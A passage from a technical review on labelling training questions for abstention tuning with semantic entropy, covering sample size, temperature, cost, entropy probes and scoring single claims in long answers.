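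Other graded scores keep the entailment judge but give partial credit. Kernel Language Entropy, as McCabe and colleagues implemented it, scores each pair of answers in both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The full BSkyB date entails the year, and the year is neutral about the full date, so the pair scores 1.5 out of 2 instead of counting as a complete disagreement. In their tests with five models of up to 12 billion parameters, Kernel Language Entropy ranked among the top three of eleven methods for detecting wrong answers, while discrete semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The methods differ in other ways too, so partial credit may not explain the whole improvement.

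Graded scores require the judge to check every pair of answers and the developer to choose extra settings, such as how quickly similarity fades. They also don't produce clusters, so the developer can't compare the largest cluster's share of answers with a cutoff such as 50% and needs another way to set the threshold.

### Questions with several right answers

Even with perfect clustering, a question with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent", can have high entropy. If ten samples were spread as evenly as possible over the seven continents, the entropy would be 1.89 nats, and almost any threshold would label the question "abstain" although every answer was right. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) makes this objection to semantic entropy in general, and includes tests on next-word prediction, where many continuations are plausible.

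All 131 questions that McCabe and colleagues used had more than one right answer. One asked for a piece by Beethoven and had 722 possible answers. Yet the number of right answers to a question poorly predicted how many different ones GPT-4o-mini gave. A model may name the same piece every time or vary its choice, and the label then depends on this tendency rather than on the model's knowledge. The problem can also affect ordinary training data. Tjandra and colleagues trained on questions from BioASQ, and in the version of BioASQ that McCabe and colleagues used, questions had up to 15 reference answers.

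Ambiguous questions can scatter a model's answers in the same way. Tian and colleagues give the example "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half. The entropy would be 0.69 even if the model were certain about his instrument. They had GPT-3.5 write more specific questions, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" This works when a developer writes the training questions, but users will still ask vague ones.

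Ambiguity may affect fewer labels than such examples suggest. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tested 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, which annotates Natural Questions for ambiguity, and 1,141 of them had more than one interpretation. Semantic entropy was no higher on the ambiguous questions than on the clear ones (AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50 for telling them apart), probably because the models usually interpreted a question the same way each time. However, two of the three groups of models tested had been fine-tuned on AmbigQA, so other models may behave differently.

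The same result means that entropy cannot identify which questions are ambiguous. To do that, Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write five clarified versions of each question and compared the answers to them. For a single model, the calculation is

total entropy = average entropy after clarification + specification uncertainty

where the total comes from pooling the answers to all the clarified versions. If the model always answers "cello" when asked about an instrument and "basketball" when asked about a sport, the average entropy after clarification is zero, and all 0.69 nats are specification uncertainty. If its answers to each clarified version are still evenly split between the same two options, the specification uncertainty is zero and the model really is unsure. For groups of models, a third term measures how far the models disagree with each other.

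Specification uncertainty detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, which is better than chance but would still mislabel many questions. The method also requires a capable model to write the clarifications and a new set of samples for each one. Removing specification uncertainty from the total does not give a better score for ignorance either. On the clear questions, the entropy that remained after clarification detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for ordinary semantic entropy.

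A developer who finds ambiguous questions can remove them from the training set or give them a different target. A model that knows the results of many races should respond to "Who won the race?" by asking which race the user means. Training it to reply "I don't know" would teach it to decline a question it could answer after one clarification.

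## How many samples are needed, at what temperature and at what cost?

Even with clear questions and perfect clustering, an agreement label depends on a few random draws, so a new set of samples from the same model can produce a different label. Using few samples or a low temperature makes the model look more certain than it is. Many researchers draw ten samples at temperature 1, largely by convention.

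### Chance in a small sample

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The chance that every sample gives the more likely answer is 33% with five samples (0.8⁵) and 11% with ten (0.8¹⁰). When all the samples agree, the estimated entropy is zero, the same as if the model always gave that answer.

If one differing sample is enough for an "abstain" label, this question is labelled "answer" 33% of the time with five samples and 11% with ten. A developer who labelled it twice, with fresh samples each time, would get different labels 44% of the time with five samples and 19% with ten.

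The largest cluster's share is also unreliable with few samples. If two answers are equally likely, the true share is 0.5, but the larger cluster will usually contain more than half the samples by chance. Its share averages 0.69 with five samples and 0.62 with ten. For a top answer with probability p, the standard error of its share is about √(p(1 − p)/M), where M is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. At p = 0.8, the error is 0.18 for five samples, 0.13 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred.

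### Why counting understates entropy

For the question with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the true entropy is 0.50 nats, but the counting estimate averages 0.44 with ten samples and 0.38 with five. The average is too low because undercounting the less likely answer lowers the estimate more than overcounting it raises the estimate. If that answer appears once in ten samples instead of twice, the estimate falls by 0.18, but if it appears three times, the estimate rises by only 0.11.

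When M is large compared with the number of possible meanings K, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2M). It is therefore larger for questions with many possible meanings, some of which the samples miss. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. If there are five possible meanings, the rarest appears on average less than once in ten samples.

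The estimate also cannot exceed ln M, the value it reaches when all M samples have different meanings. This maximum is 1.61 for five samples, 2.30 for ten and 3.00 for twenty. A model that chooses evenly among 50 answers has a true entropy of 3.91, but an estimate from ten samples is at most 2.30.

A threshold chosen for one number of samples may fail for another. With five samples, a threshold of 1.75 never produces an "abstain" label, even if all five answers differ. If one answer differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.33 with ten samples but 0.20 with twenty, so a threshold of 0.25 would produce "abstain" with ten and "answer" with twenty.

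Underestimating semantic entropy does the most harm just above the threshold, where a small error is enough to change the label from "abstain" to "answer". Far above the threshold, the label usually stays "abstain". Readjusting the threshold on validation questions corrects for the average error, but not for how much the error varies between questions.

### Getting more from the same samples

McCabe and colleagues correct the estimate with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. Clusters with only one sample suggest that more meanings remain unseen. If f₁ is the number of such clusters, the estimated coverage of the samples is C = 1 − f₁/M. The corrected entropy is

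H = −Σ C p ln(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)^M)

where p is each cluster's share of the samples. Multiplying by C leaves room for unseen meanings, and the denominator gives extra weight to rare clusters, since samples often miss meanings like them. In the Canberra example, with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the coverage is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

Their final version also estimates the number of meanings from the judge's entailment probabilities and uses whichever estimate is higher. They compared ten-sample estimates with the entropy from 100 samples for five models on four datasets. The corrected version had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.78 to 0.50 on SQuAD and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ.

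The correction can make clustering errors worse. If the judge wrongly puts one of ten answers with the same meaning in its own cluster, the entropy is 0.33 instead of zero. The coverage formula counts the lone answer as evidence of unseen meanings and raises the entropy to 0.53, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. The formula also leaves the entropy at zero when all the samples agree, so it cannot help when a small sample agrees by chance.

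A Bayesian estimator can. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a prior belief about how a model might divide its probability among K meanings, then update it with each sample. In the simplest version, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(Kα + M + 1) − Σ ((α + c)/(Kα + M)) ψ(α + c + 1)

where c is the number of samples with each meaning, α sets the strength of the prior and ψ is a standard function called the digamma function. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.46 after two matching samples, 0.35 after five and 0.25 after ten. The counting estimate is zero in all three cases.

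The full method also uses the model's own probabilities and a separate set of questions. The probabilities set a minimum for each meaning, so if the model gave the wording "Paris" a probability of 0.7, the meaning must have a probability of at least 0.7. The separate questions indicate how many meanings to expect. Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on three models and four datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers over the 12 combinations.

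| Samples | Counting estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

In the main experiment on the Bayesian method, where the number of samples varied between questions, the method needed 41% fewer generations on average for the same AUROC. This reduction is less certain for a small labelling job, because the experiment also used 100 answers to each of 200 separate questions per dataset to learn how many meanings to expect. Repeating that step would take 20,000 generations, as many as drawing ten samples for each of 2,000 training questions. The method also needs the model's output probabilities.

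### Do ten samples beat five?

Chejarla compared three, five and ten samples at temperature 0.8, using eight open models and 6,000 questions. The table shows semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting errors in the most common sampled answer and in the default answer. The prices are for generating the samples through a hosted service in November 2026.

| Samples | AUROC, most common answer | AUROC, default answer | Price per 1,000 questions |
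|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.808 | 0.786 | $0.21 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.814 | $0.35 |
| 10 | 0.829 | 0.835 | $0.71 |

Judged on the most common answer, doubling the samples from five to ten added only half a point, and ten samples did worse than five on three of the eight models. Judged on the default answer, which matters more for abstention tuning, ten samples added about two points and did better than five on those three models too.

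These scores also used the model's stated confidence to break ties. Ties are more common with few samples, so this raised the scores for small sample sizes most. Without tie-breaking, the AUROC for the most common answer was 0.733, 0.765 and 0.784. A developer who labels questions by agreement alone can expect extra samples to help somewhat more than the second column shows.

An and Xu varied the number of answers sampled per question in FiSCoRe, training Qwen2.5-7B and testing it on trivia. Reliability and accuracy improved up to about ten answers, and gains after that were negligible. This is only indirect evidence of how many samples fixed labels need, because in reinforcement learning, sampling more answers per question also gives a steadier estimate of each answer's advantage.

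Five samples per question may be enough if using fewer samples lets a developer label twice as many questions for the same money. Since random labelling errors do little harm, 4,000 questions with five samples each could train a model as well as 2,000 with ten. This is a guess, and testing it would require training models both ways.

### Temperature

Temperature changes how often a model gives its less likely answers, so it changes the labels. The table shows the probability of the top answer at three temperatures for two invented questions with one-token answers.

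| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at 0.8, one rival at 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One answer at 0.9, 1,000 others at 0.0001 each | over 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Lowering the temperature makes alternative answers less likely to appear in the samples. On the first question, the chance that all ten samples give the top answer rises from 11% at temperature 1 to 55% at temperature 0.5. A high temperature makes samples disagree even when the model has learned the answer. On the second question, each alternative is implausible, but there are so many that together they are more likely than the top answer at temperature 2.

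One argument for temperature 1 is that the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues also found base models to be semantically calibrated at this temperature. But few researchers have tuned the temperature for labelling. Ciosek and colleagues took temperature 1 from earlier work and say they did not tune it because generating responses was expensive.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that models give to questions they can answer correctly under another prompt. At temperature 1, between 11% and 31% of these errors counted as certain by semantic entropy in two versions of Mistral 7B. At temperature 0.5, more of them did. Agreement labels made at the lower temperature would therefore probably let more wrong answers into the training data, unless the developer also lowered the threshold.

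Gold-answer labels seem less sensitive. Simhi and colleagues sorted 1,000 trivia questions by whether a model answered them correctly always, sometimes or never. They then varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, the number of samples from five to ten, the answer length and the prompt. On average, two set-ups put 92% to 94% of the questions in the same group. Removing the example questions from the prompt had the largest effect, lowering the match to about 80%. This does not show that agreement labels are equally stable. When a model never answers a question correctly, the agreement label depends on whether its wrong answers match each other, while the gold-answer label is the same either way.

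Evidence from reasoning tasks is mixed:

- *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured the entropy of a small model's next-token probabilities on competition mathematics. On easy and medium problems, entropy rose faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in right ones, so some extra heat could help to separate them. On hard problems, right solutions did not always have low entropy.
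- *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compared chains of reasoning whose entropy fell at every step with other chains. The first group was more accurate by 23 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. With 300 problems, these figures do not show a clear best setting.
- *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) looked for the temperature that made majority votes most accurate. It was often near 1 with many samples and lower with few. The best setting for a correct vote need not be the best for detecting ignorance.

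Anyone who weights samples by probability should also check which temperature the probabilities refer to. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common inference software reports probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature was used for sampling. With samples drawn at temperature 0.5, the counting and weighted estimates would then describe different distributions.

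### The price of a dataset

The semantic-entropy procedure needs ten samples and a default answer for each training question. For 2,000 questions, it needs 20,000 samples, 2,000 default answers and up to 180,000 checks by the judge. The table compares this with other ways of labelling the same questions.

| Labels | Generations | Entailment checks | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers, one reply each | 2,000 | none | 2,000 |
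| Token probability of one reply | 2,000 | none | none |
| Agreement, five samples | 12,000 | up to 40,000 | none |
| Agreement, ten samples | 22,000 | up to 180,000 | none |

These figures leave out the data and compute needed to choose a threshold. Tjandra and colleagues needed 500 gold answers to choose theirs, and they processed 126,000 examples to train their nine trial models. That training may well have taken more compute than generating the samples.

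If all ten answers to every question agree, greedy clustering needs only 36,000 checks. The developer can avoid more checks by skipping the judge when two answers are word-for-word the same. In the Canberra example, this cuts the comparisons from 12 to 8.

At Chejarla's prices, ten short samples for each of 2,000 questions would cost about $1.42. The judge would add to this, and a 70-billion-parameter judge could easily cost more than the samples. The total is still probably small compared with paying experts, since 2,000 gold answers would cost $2,000 even at an assumed price of $1 each. But if the dataset already has an answer key, gold-answer labels are cheaper. The developer pays for agreement labels only once, but would have to pay for samples on every user's question if the system sampled before answering.

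Token probability takes even less compute, because the developer has to generate the default answer anyway and that also produces its probability. But it is a weaker signal. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, the likelihood of a single low-temperature answer had an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for counting five samples. It may still be good enough for training, since the models that Asaria and colleagues tuned on token probabilities did about as well as those tuned on gold-answer labels.

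### Stopping early

A developer can save samples by stopping once the remaining draws can't change the label. Suppose the developer plans to draw ten samples and uses an entropy threshold of 1. After seven matching answers, the highest possible entropy is 0.94, from a 7/1/1/1 split, so the label must be "answer". After five different answers, the lowest possible entropy is 1.23, from a 6/1/1/1/1 split, so the label must be "abstain". If the rule is instead that at least half the samples must agree, five matching answers are enough for the label "answer".

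Ciosek and colleagues stop sampling once their entropy estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. Sampling should stop when the posterior variance of the entropy falls below a chosen limit. The paper reverses this inequality in both the text and the algorithm, so code that copies it would stop while the estimate was still imprecise.

Stopping after a few matching answers is riskier. If a model gives its top answer with probability 0.8, three samples will all give that answer 51% of the time. Chejarla tested a scheme that drew three samples and made two more calls, one of them to a different model, only if the samples disagreed, which happened on 23% of questions. The AUROC for detecting errors in the default answer rose from 0.786 to 0.795, still below the 0.814 from drawing five samples. The scheme could not catch questions where the model was uncertain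 but happened to give the same answer three times, because it made no extra calls on them.

### When the model changes

If a developer switches to a new model, the old agreement labels may be wrong, and so may the "answer" targets, which are the old model's own replies. Gold answers remain usable as long as the facts do not change. The labels made from them still need updating, but that takes one new reply per question instead of eleven.

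Models of similar size can differ considerably in what they know. Simhi and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B in pairs. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair could reliably answer, both could answer about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. Labels made for one of these models would therefore be wrong for another on many questions. A new version of the same model might change less, but this comparison does not measure how much.

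A developer could check whether old labels still hold by relabelling 200 random questions with the new model, which takes 2,000 samples. Some labels would change by chance even if the model had stayed the same, so the developer should also relabel those questions with the old model and compare how often the labels change in each case.

Reinforcement-learning methods such as FiSCoRe avoid stale labels and don't necessarily need more samples. An and Xu generated ten answers per question in a single pass through the training data, about as many as a developer would need to label the same questions once. However, the judge has to run during training.

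## Can a probe replace the sampling?

To get an uncertainty score by sampling, a developer has to generate about ten extra answers for every user's question. A semantic entropy probe needs these samples only during training. It is a linear classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. On familiar kinds of question, these probes usually detect errors somewhat less well than sampling does. Their main claimed advantage over probes trained on gold answers is that they work better on new kinds of question, but the evidence for this comes mostly from 2024.

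### How to train a semantic entropy probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer adds an update to this list, and the version after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction, without changing the language model.

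Kossen and colleagues trained their probes in five steps:

1. Generate one answer to each training question at temperature zero, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.
3. Sort the ten answers by meaning and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
4. Choose a threshold that splits the questions into "high" and "low" entropy.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "high" or "low" from the hidden state.

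The paper's formula for step 3 mistakenly divides each cluster's size by the number of clusters instead of the number of samples. In the Canberra example, with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33.

The threshold in step 4 makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. It minimises

Σ_low (H − mean of low group)² + Σ_high (H − mean of high group)²

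where H is a question's semantic entropy. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. Splitting them three and three gives a total squared error of 1.05. Moving the 0.90 question into the low group reduces the total to 0.78, the lowest possible, so any threshold between 0.90 and 1.61 will do. Kossen and colleagues found that this rule worked slightly better than putting half of the questions in each group.

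The logistic regression in step 5 calculates

p(high) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels high probability, with a penalty for large weights. The penalty matters because the probes have many weights and few examples. For their main results, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, so the probe for Llama 2 7B had 20,480 weights and only 2,000 training questions. Without a penalty, a probe that size could fit even random labels.

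### Reading the state before or after the answer

A probe can read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the answer. Reading it before the answer adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the question anyway, and it lets a system decline without generating a reply. Reading it after the answer lets the probe use what the model wrote, and this predicted semantic entropy slightly better in the 2024 experiments.

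With short answers and the later reading, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look. For Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, the probe did very well even in early layers, probably because BioASQ has many yes-no questions. These allow few different answers and tend to have low entropy, so a probe could score well just by recognising them.

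Kossen and colleagues tested whether a probe followed the model's uncertainty by giving Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe was trained only on questions without passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy also fell, from mostly around 0.9. This is good evidence that the probe does more than recognise difficult topics, since the questions were the same. However, the test did not include passages without the answer, which would have shown whether a longer prompt alone lowers the prediction. Elsewhere, the paper lists an accuracy of 64.8% for the same model and dataset, and it does not explain the difference from 26%.

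### Entropy probes and accuracy probes

An accuracy probe has the same form as a semantic entropy probe, but its training labels show whether the model's answer matched the gold answer. Kossen and colleagues compared how well the two probes detected wrong answers. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the probes performed almost equally well. The entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 2.8 points above the accuracy probe's to 2.0 points below it, depending on the model and answer length.

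On datasets that neither probe was trained on, the entropy probe outperformed the other probe in every setting. Its lead was 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.7 for Llama 2 7B and 6.2 for Llama 3 70B, and the smallest was 2.2, for Llama 2 70B. Sampling still did better than either probe but took about ten times as much compute.

Two details make the size of the lead uncertain. First, Kossen and colleagues chose the layers separately for each kind of probe. For Llama 3 70B, the entropy probe used the last five of 80 layers and the accuracy probe used layers 31 to 35, so the probes differed in more than their labels. This probably does not explain the whole lead, because for Llama 2 7B the entropy probe was also ahead at most individual layers. Second, the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the test. According to a figure caption, each probe was trained on every dataset except the one used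 for testing, but according to the appendix, each was trained on a single dataset. An accuracy probe trained on only one dataset can more easily learn features that do not apply elsewhere.

### Why might entropy probes transfer better?

One explanation from Kossen and colleagues is that agreement is easier to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model. In their experiments, hidden states predicted entropy better than correctness. But an easier target should also help on familiar data, where the two probes detected errors about equally well.

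They also suggest that accuracy probes learn features specific to the training dataset. If a model answers geography questions well and sport questions badly, a probe can predict correctness by recognising the subject, but this doesn't help with medical questions. This explanation fits the results better because it predicts a difference only on new data. However, entropy probes can use the same kind of shortcut by recognising yes-no questions.

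Later work with gold-answer labels mostly supports the second explanation. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. The directions from one average to the other were nearly perpendicular between datasets but much more consistent within a dataset. Over six transfers between datasets, probes did better when the two datasets' directions were more alike (correlation 0.86).

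Accuracy probes also often lose much of their value on new data:

- In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers that read selected neurons lost an average of 0.22 AUROC when moved to another subject area, and at least 0.16 in each of five models. Those trained on computer code were close to chance on every other subject.
- In *TriLens* (2026), the average AUROC of an accuracy probe called SAPLMA fell from 0.778 to 0.678 on new datasets. A probe that read entropies calculated at each layer fell only from 0.907 to 0.848, so the information a probe reads may matter as much as its labels.

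Some probes are exceptions and do transfer to new datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports useful transfer in all six directions between three datasets for Gemma 3 4B. Its probe trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than the probe trained on BioASQ itself. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), transfer depended on the model. On new datasets, a probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while those for Gemma and Qwen did worse than that simple guess. A probe can fail this comparison even if it ranks questions well, because its cutoff may not suit the new dataset.

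These experiments confirm that transfer is a problem for accuracy probes, but they do not show that entropy labels solve it. Ni and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since gold answers transferred better on average than agreement labels. However, their gold-labelled questions came from five datasets, so a probe could rely less on features that predict correctness in only one. Entropy labels may therefore have the greatest advantage when the available gold answers cover only a narrow range of questions.

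### Results on newer models

Two papers repeated the comparison on newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using probes that read the hidden state before the answer. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Every probe was tested on the dataset it was trained on, so these results don't measure how well the probes transfer to other datasets.

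| Test | Sampled semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, seven models | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU without answer options, seven models | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| TriviaQA, four models | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ, four models | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA, four models | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The entropy probe scored 0.04 to 0.09 below sampling. The accuracy probe beat the entropy probe in four of the five rows and matched it on BioASQ. A developer who has gold answers for the right kind of question therefore has little reason to train only an entropy probe.

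In the four-model experiments, a second logistic regression combined the two probes' scores and raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.82, about the same as sampling. On BioASQ and MedicalQA, the combination was only slightly better than the accuracy probe alone. The combination needs gold answers for training, but no sampling once it is in use.

### Semantic self-distillation

A semantic entropy probe reduces a model's possible answers to one number. Semantic self-distillation, introduced by Phillips and colleagues, trains a small network to predict the whole spread of answers from the hidden state at the end of the question.

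For each of 4,000 training questions, they sampled 32 answers at temperature 1. They computed an embedding of each answer and compressed it to 16 numbers. The small network, called the student, takes the hidden state and outputs a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped clouds in this 16-dimensional space, each with its own weight, centre and width. Training adjusts the student so that the clouds cover the places where the sampled answers fell:

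maximise Σ over questions of (1/32) Σ log q(z | h)

Here z is the embedding of a sampled answer, h is the hidden state and q is the density the student predicts. The method needs no entailment judge or clustering.

The uncertainty score is the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log ∫ q(z)² dz, which has an exact formula for this kind of mixture. With separate clusters, it simplifies to −ln Σ p², where the sum is the chance that two random answers have the same meaning. For the Canberra example, this chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, which gives a score of 0.78.

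The student detected wrong answers less well than the simpler entropy probe on TriviaQA (0.708 against 0.759) and about as well on MMLU (0.623 against 0.628). On TriviaQA, it slightly beat a score based on the spread of the 32 sampled embeddings (0.699 on average). Phillips and colleagues suggest that the student smooths the scores. Sampling assigns zero uncertainty whenever all the answers agree, while the student can still assign some if the hidden state resembles those of questions with scattered answers. But compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers also weakened the sampled score. With 128 numbers, the sampled score rose to 0.757, while the student scored 0.703.

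The predicted density can also score a particular answer. It separated the model's own answer from an answer to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95 for most models. It was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52 to 0.62), presumably because a wrong answer to a question about capitals is usually still a city.

The student's quality varied between models. Phillips and colleagues measured how closely its uncertainty ranking of questions matched the ranking from the samples. In one set of experiments, the average correlation was 0.60 for Ministral 8B but 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, and students that matched the samples better generally detected errors better. They recommend checking this match on held-out questions before using a student. The check requires more samples but no gold answers, so it cannot show whether disagreement among the samples is a good sign of error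 on those questions.

Phillips and colleagues also tested students trained on TriviaQA on MMLU, and vice versa, without retraining, using three models. Compared with students trained and tested on the same dataset, average AUROC fell by 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU. Students trained on MMLU scored only 0.64 there, so the transferred students lost more than a third of that advantage over the chance level of 0.5. Phillips and colleagues did not transfer an accuracy probe, so this experiment does not show whether training on the spread of answers transfers better than training on gold answers.

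### Using a probe to decline or label questions

A system can use a probe as a gate by declining every question whose predicted probability of high entropy is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, Phillips and colleagues set a target risk and used questions with gold answers to find the loosest threshold that met it. They then measured the risk on new questions from the same dataset, for targets between 5% and 30%. With the entropy probe, the actual risk differed from the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 19 on BioASQ. With sampling, the figures were 8 and 11. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so chance accounts for some of these differences, but a developer can't assume that a gate will meet its target risk.

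A probe could also produce agreement labels for abstention tuning. Labelling 100,000 questions with ten samples each takes a million generations. A developer could instead sample answers to only 2,000 of the questions, train a probe on the results and use it to label the other 98,000 with one pass over each question. Tuning would still require default answers as targets for the questions labelled "answer". But Kossen and colleagues tested their probes only as detectors, not as a source of labels for tuning.

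A large set of probe labels may be less useful than it looks, because the probe learned about disagreement only from the 2,000 sampled questions. Its errors are also likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of question. A probe that recognises yes-no questions might label nearly all of them "answer", and Yue and Vance found that concentrated errors like these carry over to the trained model. One compromise would be to accept the probe's label when its prediction is near 0 or 1 and sample answers otherwise.

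A probe also inherits the faults of the entropy scores it trained on. If the judge often splits equivalent dates into separate clusters, the probe can learn to predict high entropy for questions about dates. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the probe is trained to predict low entropy for that question. The sampling settings also affect the scores. Kossen and colleagues drew each token only from the most likely options that together made up 90% of the probability. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.92, this rule excludes every other answer, and the entropy is always zero.

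The "high" and "low" labels also depend on the training questions, because the threshold comes from the spread of their entropies, not from how harmful a wrong answer would be. The same question could be labeled "high" in an easy dataset and "low" in a hard one. A developer who needs a particular trade-off between risk and coverage should therefore choose a separate cutoff for the probe's output.

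Probes require access to hidden states, so a developer cannot train one for a model that returns only text. Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, so a probe trained before abstention tuning may not work properly afterwards. To check the probe, the developer needs fresh samples from the tuned model.

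## How can agreement label single claims in a long answer?

One "I don't know" suits a question with a single answer, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, and a model may know some of them and guess the rest. Readers lose the claims it knew if it declines to write the biography, and get the guesses too if it writes everything. To train a model to treat these claims differently, a developer needs a score for each one. Tian and colleagues got such scores from repeated sampling in 2023 and used them to train models to make fewer false claims. Most later training methods for long answers use trusted reference texts, such as Wikipedia, to decide which claims are doubtful.

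### Why whole texts are hard to score

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model's confidence may be high for her nationality, profession and year of birth but low for the day, and a single score for the sentence cannot show this difference.

A single score for the whole biography is even less useful. Ten sampled biographies of one person will usually include different facts, so none entails another. The semantic entropy is then 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, even if every claim is true. Most long texts also contain an error. If a biography has 17 claims and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 83%. A model that declined every biography containing an error would decline about five out of six.

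### Scoring claims by sampling

Tian and colleagues call their method reference-free because it needs no trusted text to check claims against. It works as follows:

1. Sample several texts for each prompt at temperature 1. They used ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each text into atomic claims, each containing one fact.
3. Have GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question about that fact.
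4. Sample 20 answers to each question and group the equivalent ones.
5. Use the largest-cluster share as the claim's score.
6. Average the scores of all the claims in a text.
7. Compare every two texts written for the same prompt, and mark the one with the higher average as preferred.
8. Train the model on these pairs.

A vague question in step 3 can make a model look unsure of something it knows. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, if the question asks what he plays rather than which instrument he plays, the claim that he plays the cello may score 0.5 instead of 1.

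This false uncertainty can reverse a preference. Suppose biography A gives his instrument (1.0), birthplace (0.9) and year of birth (0.8), for an average of 0.90. Biography B replaces the instrument with a doubtful claim about a collaborator (0.6), for an average of 0.77. With the vague question, A's average falls to 0.73, below B's, and the model learns to prefer the biography with the doubtful claim.

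*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes writing five questions per claim and averaging their scores as a safeguard. If only one of the five is vague, the cello claim scores 0.9 instead of 0.5. However, the method needs five times as many samples.

The score can also be high when the answers contradict the claim, because it measures only whether the 20 answers agree with each other. If a biography gives Ma's birth year as 1951 and 18 of the 20 answers give 1955, the claim still scores 0.9. A safer score would be the share of answers that match the claim, which here is at most 0.1.

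Yes-no questions also cause problems. Tian and colleagues included some among the example questions they gave GPT-3.5 for medical claims, such as whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a lump. Answers to a yes-no question can form only two clusters, so the score cannot fall below 0.5. The question also contains the claim, which may make the model more likely to say yes.

Scoring claims takes far more samples than scoring short questions. The training set had 296 people with ten biographies each, or 2,960 in total. If each biography had 26 claims, about the average for Llama 1 after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring them all would take 1.5 million sampled answers. At the prices Chejarla reported for short answers, these would cost about $110, not counting the calls to GPT-3.5. Human fact-checking would cost nearly $12,000, based on the price Tian and colleagues cite of about $2,000 for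 505 biographies.

Another method takes less compute because it skips the questions and resamples only the names and other entities in the text. A model trained on these scores got 69% of the facts in its biographies right, compared with 78% to 84% when the scores came from questions.

### Direct preference optimisation

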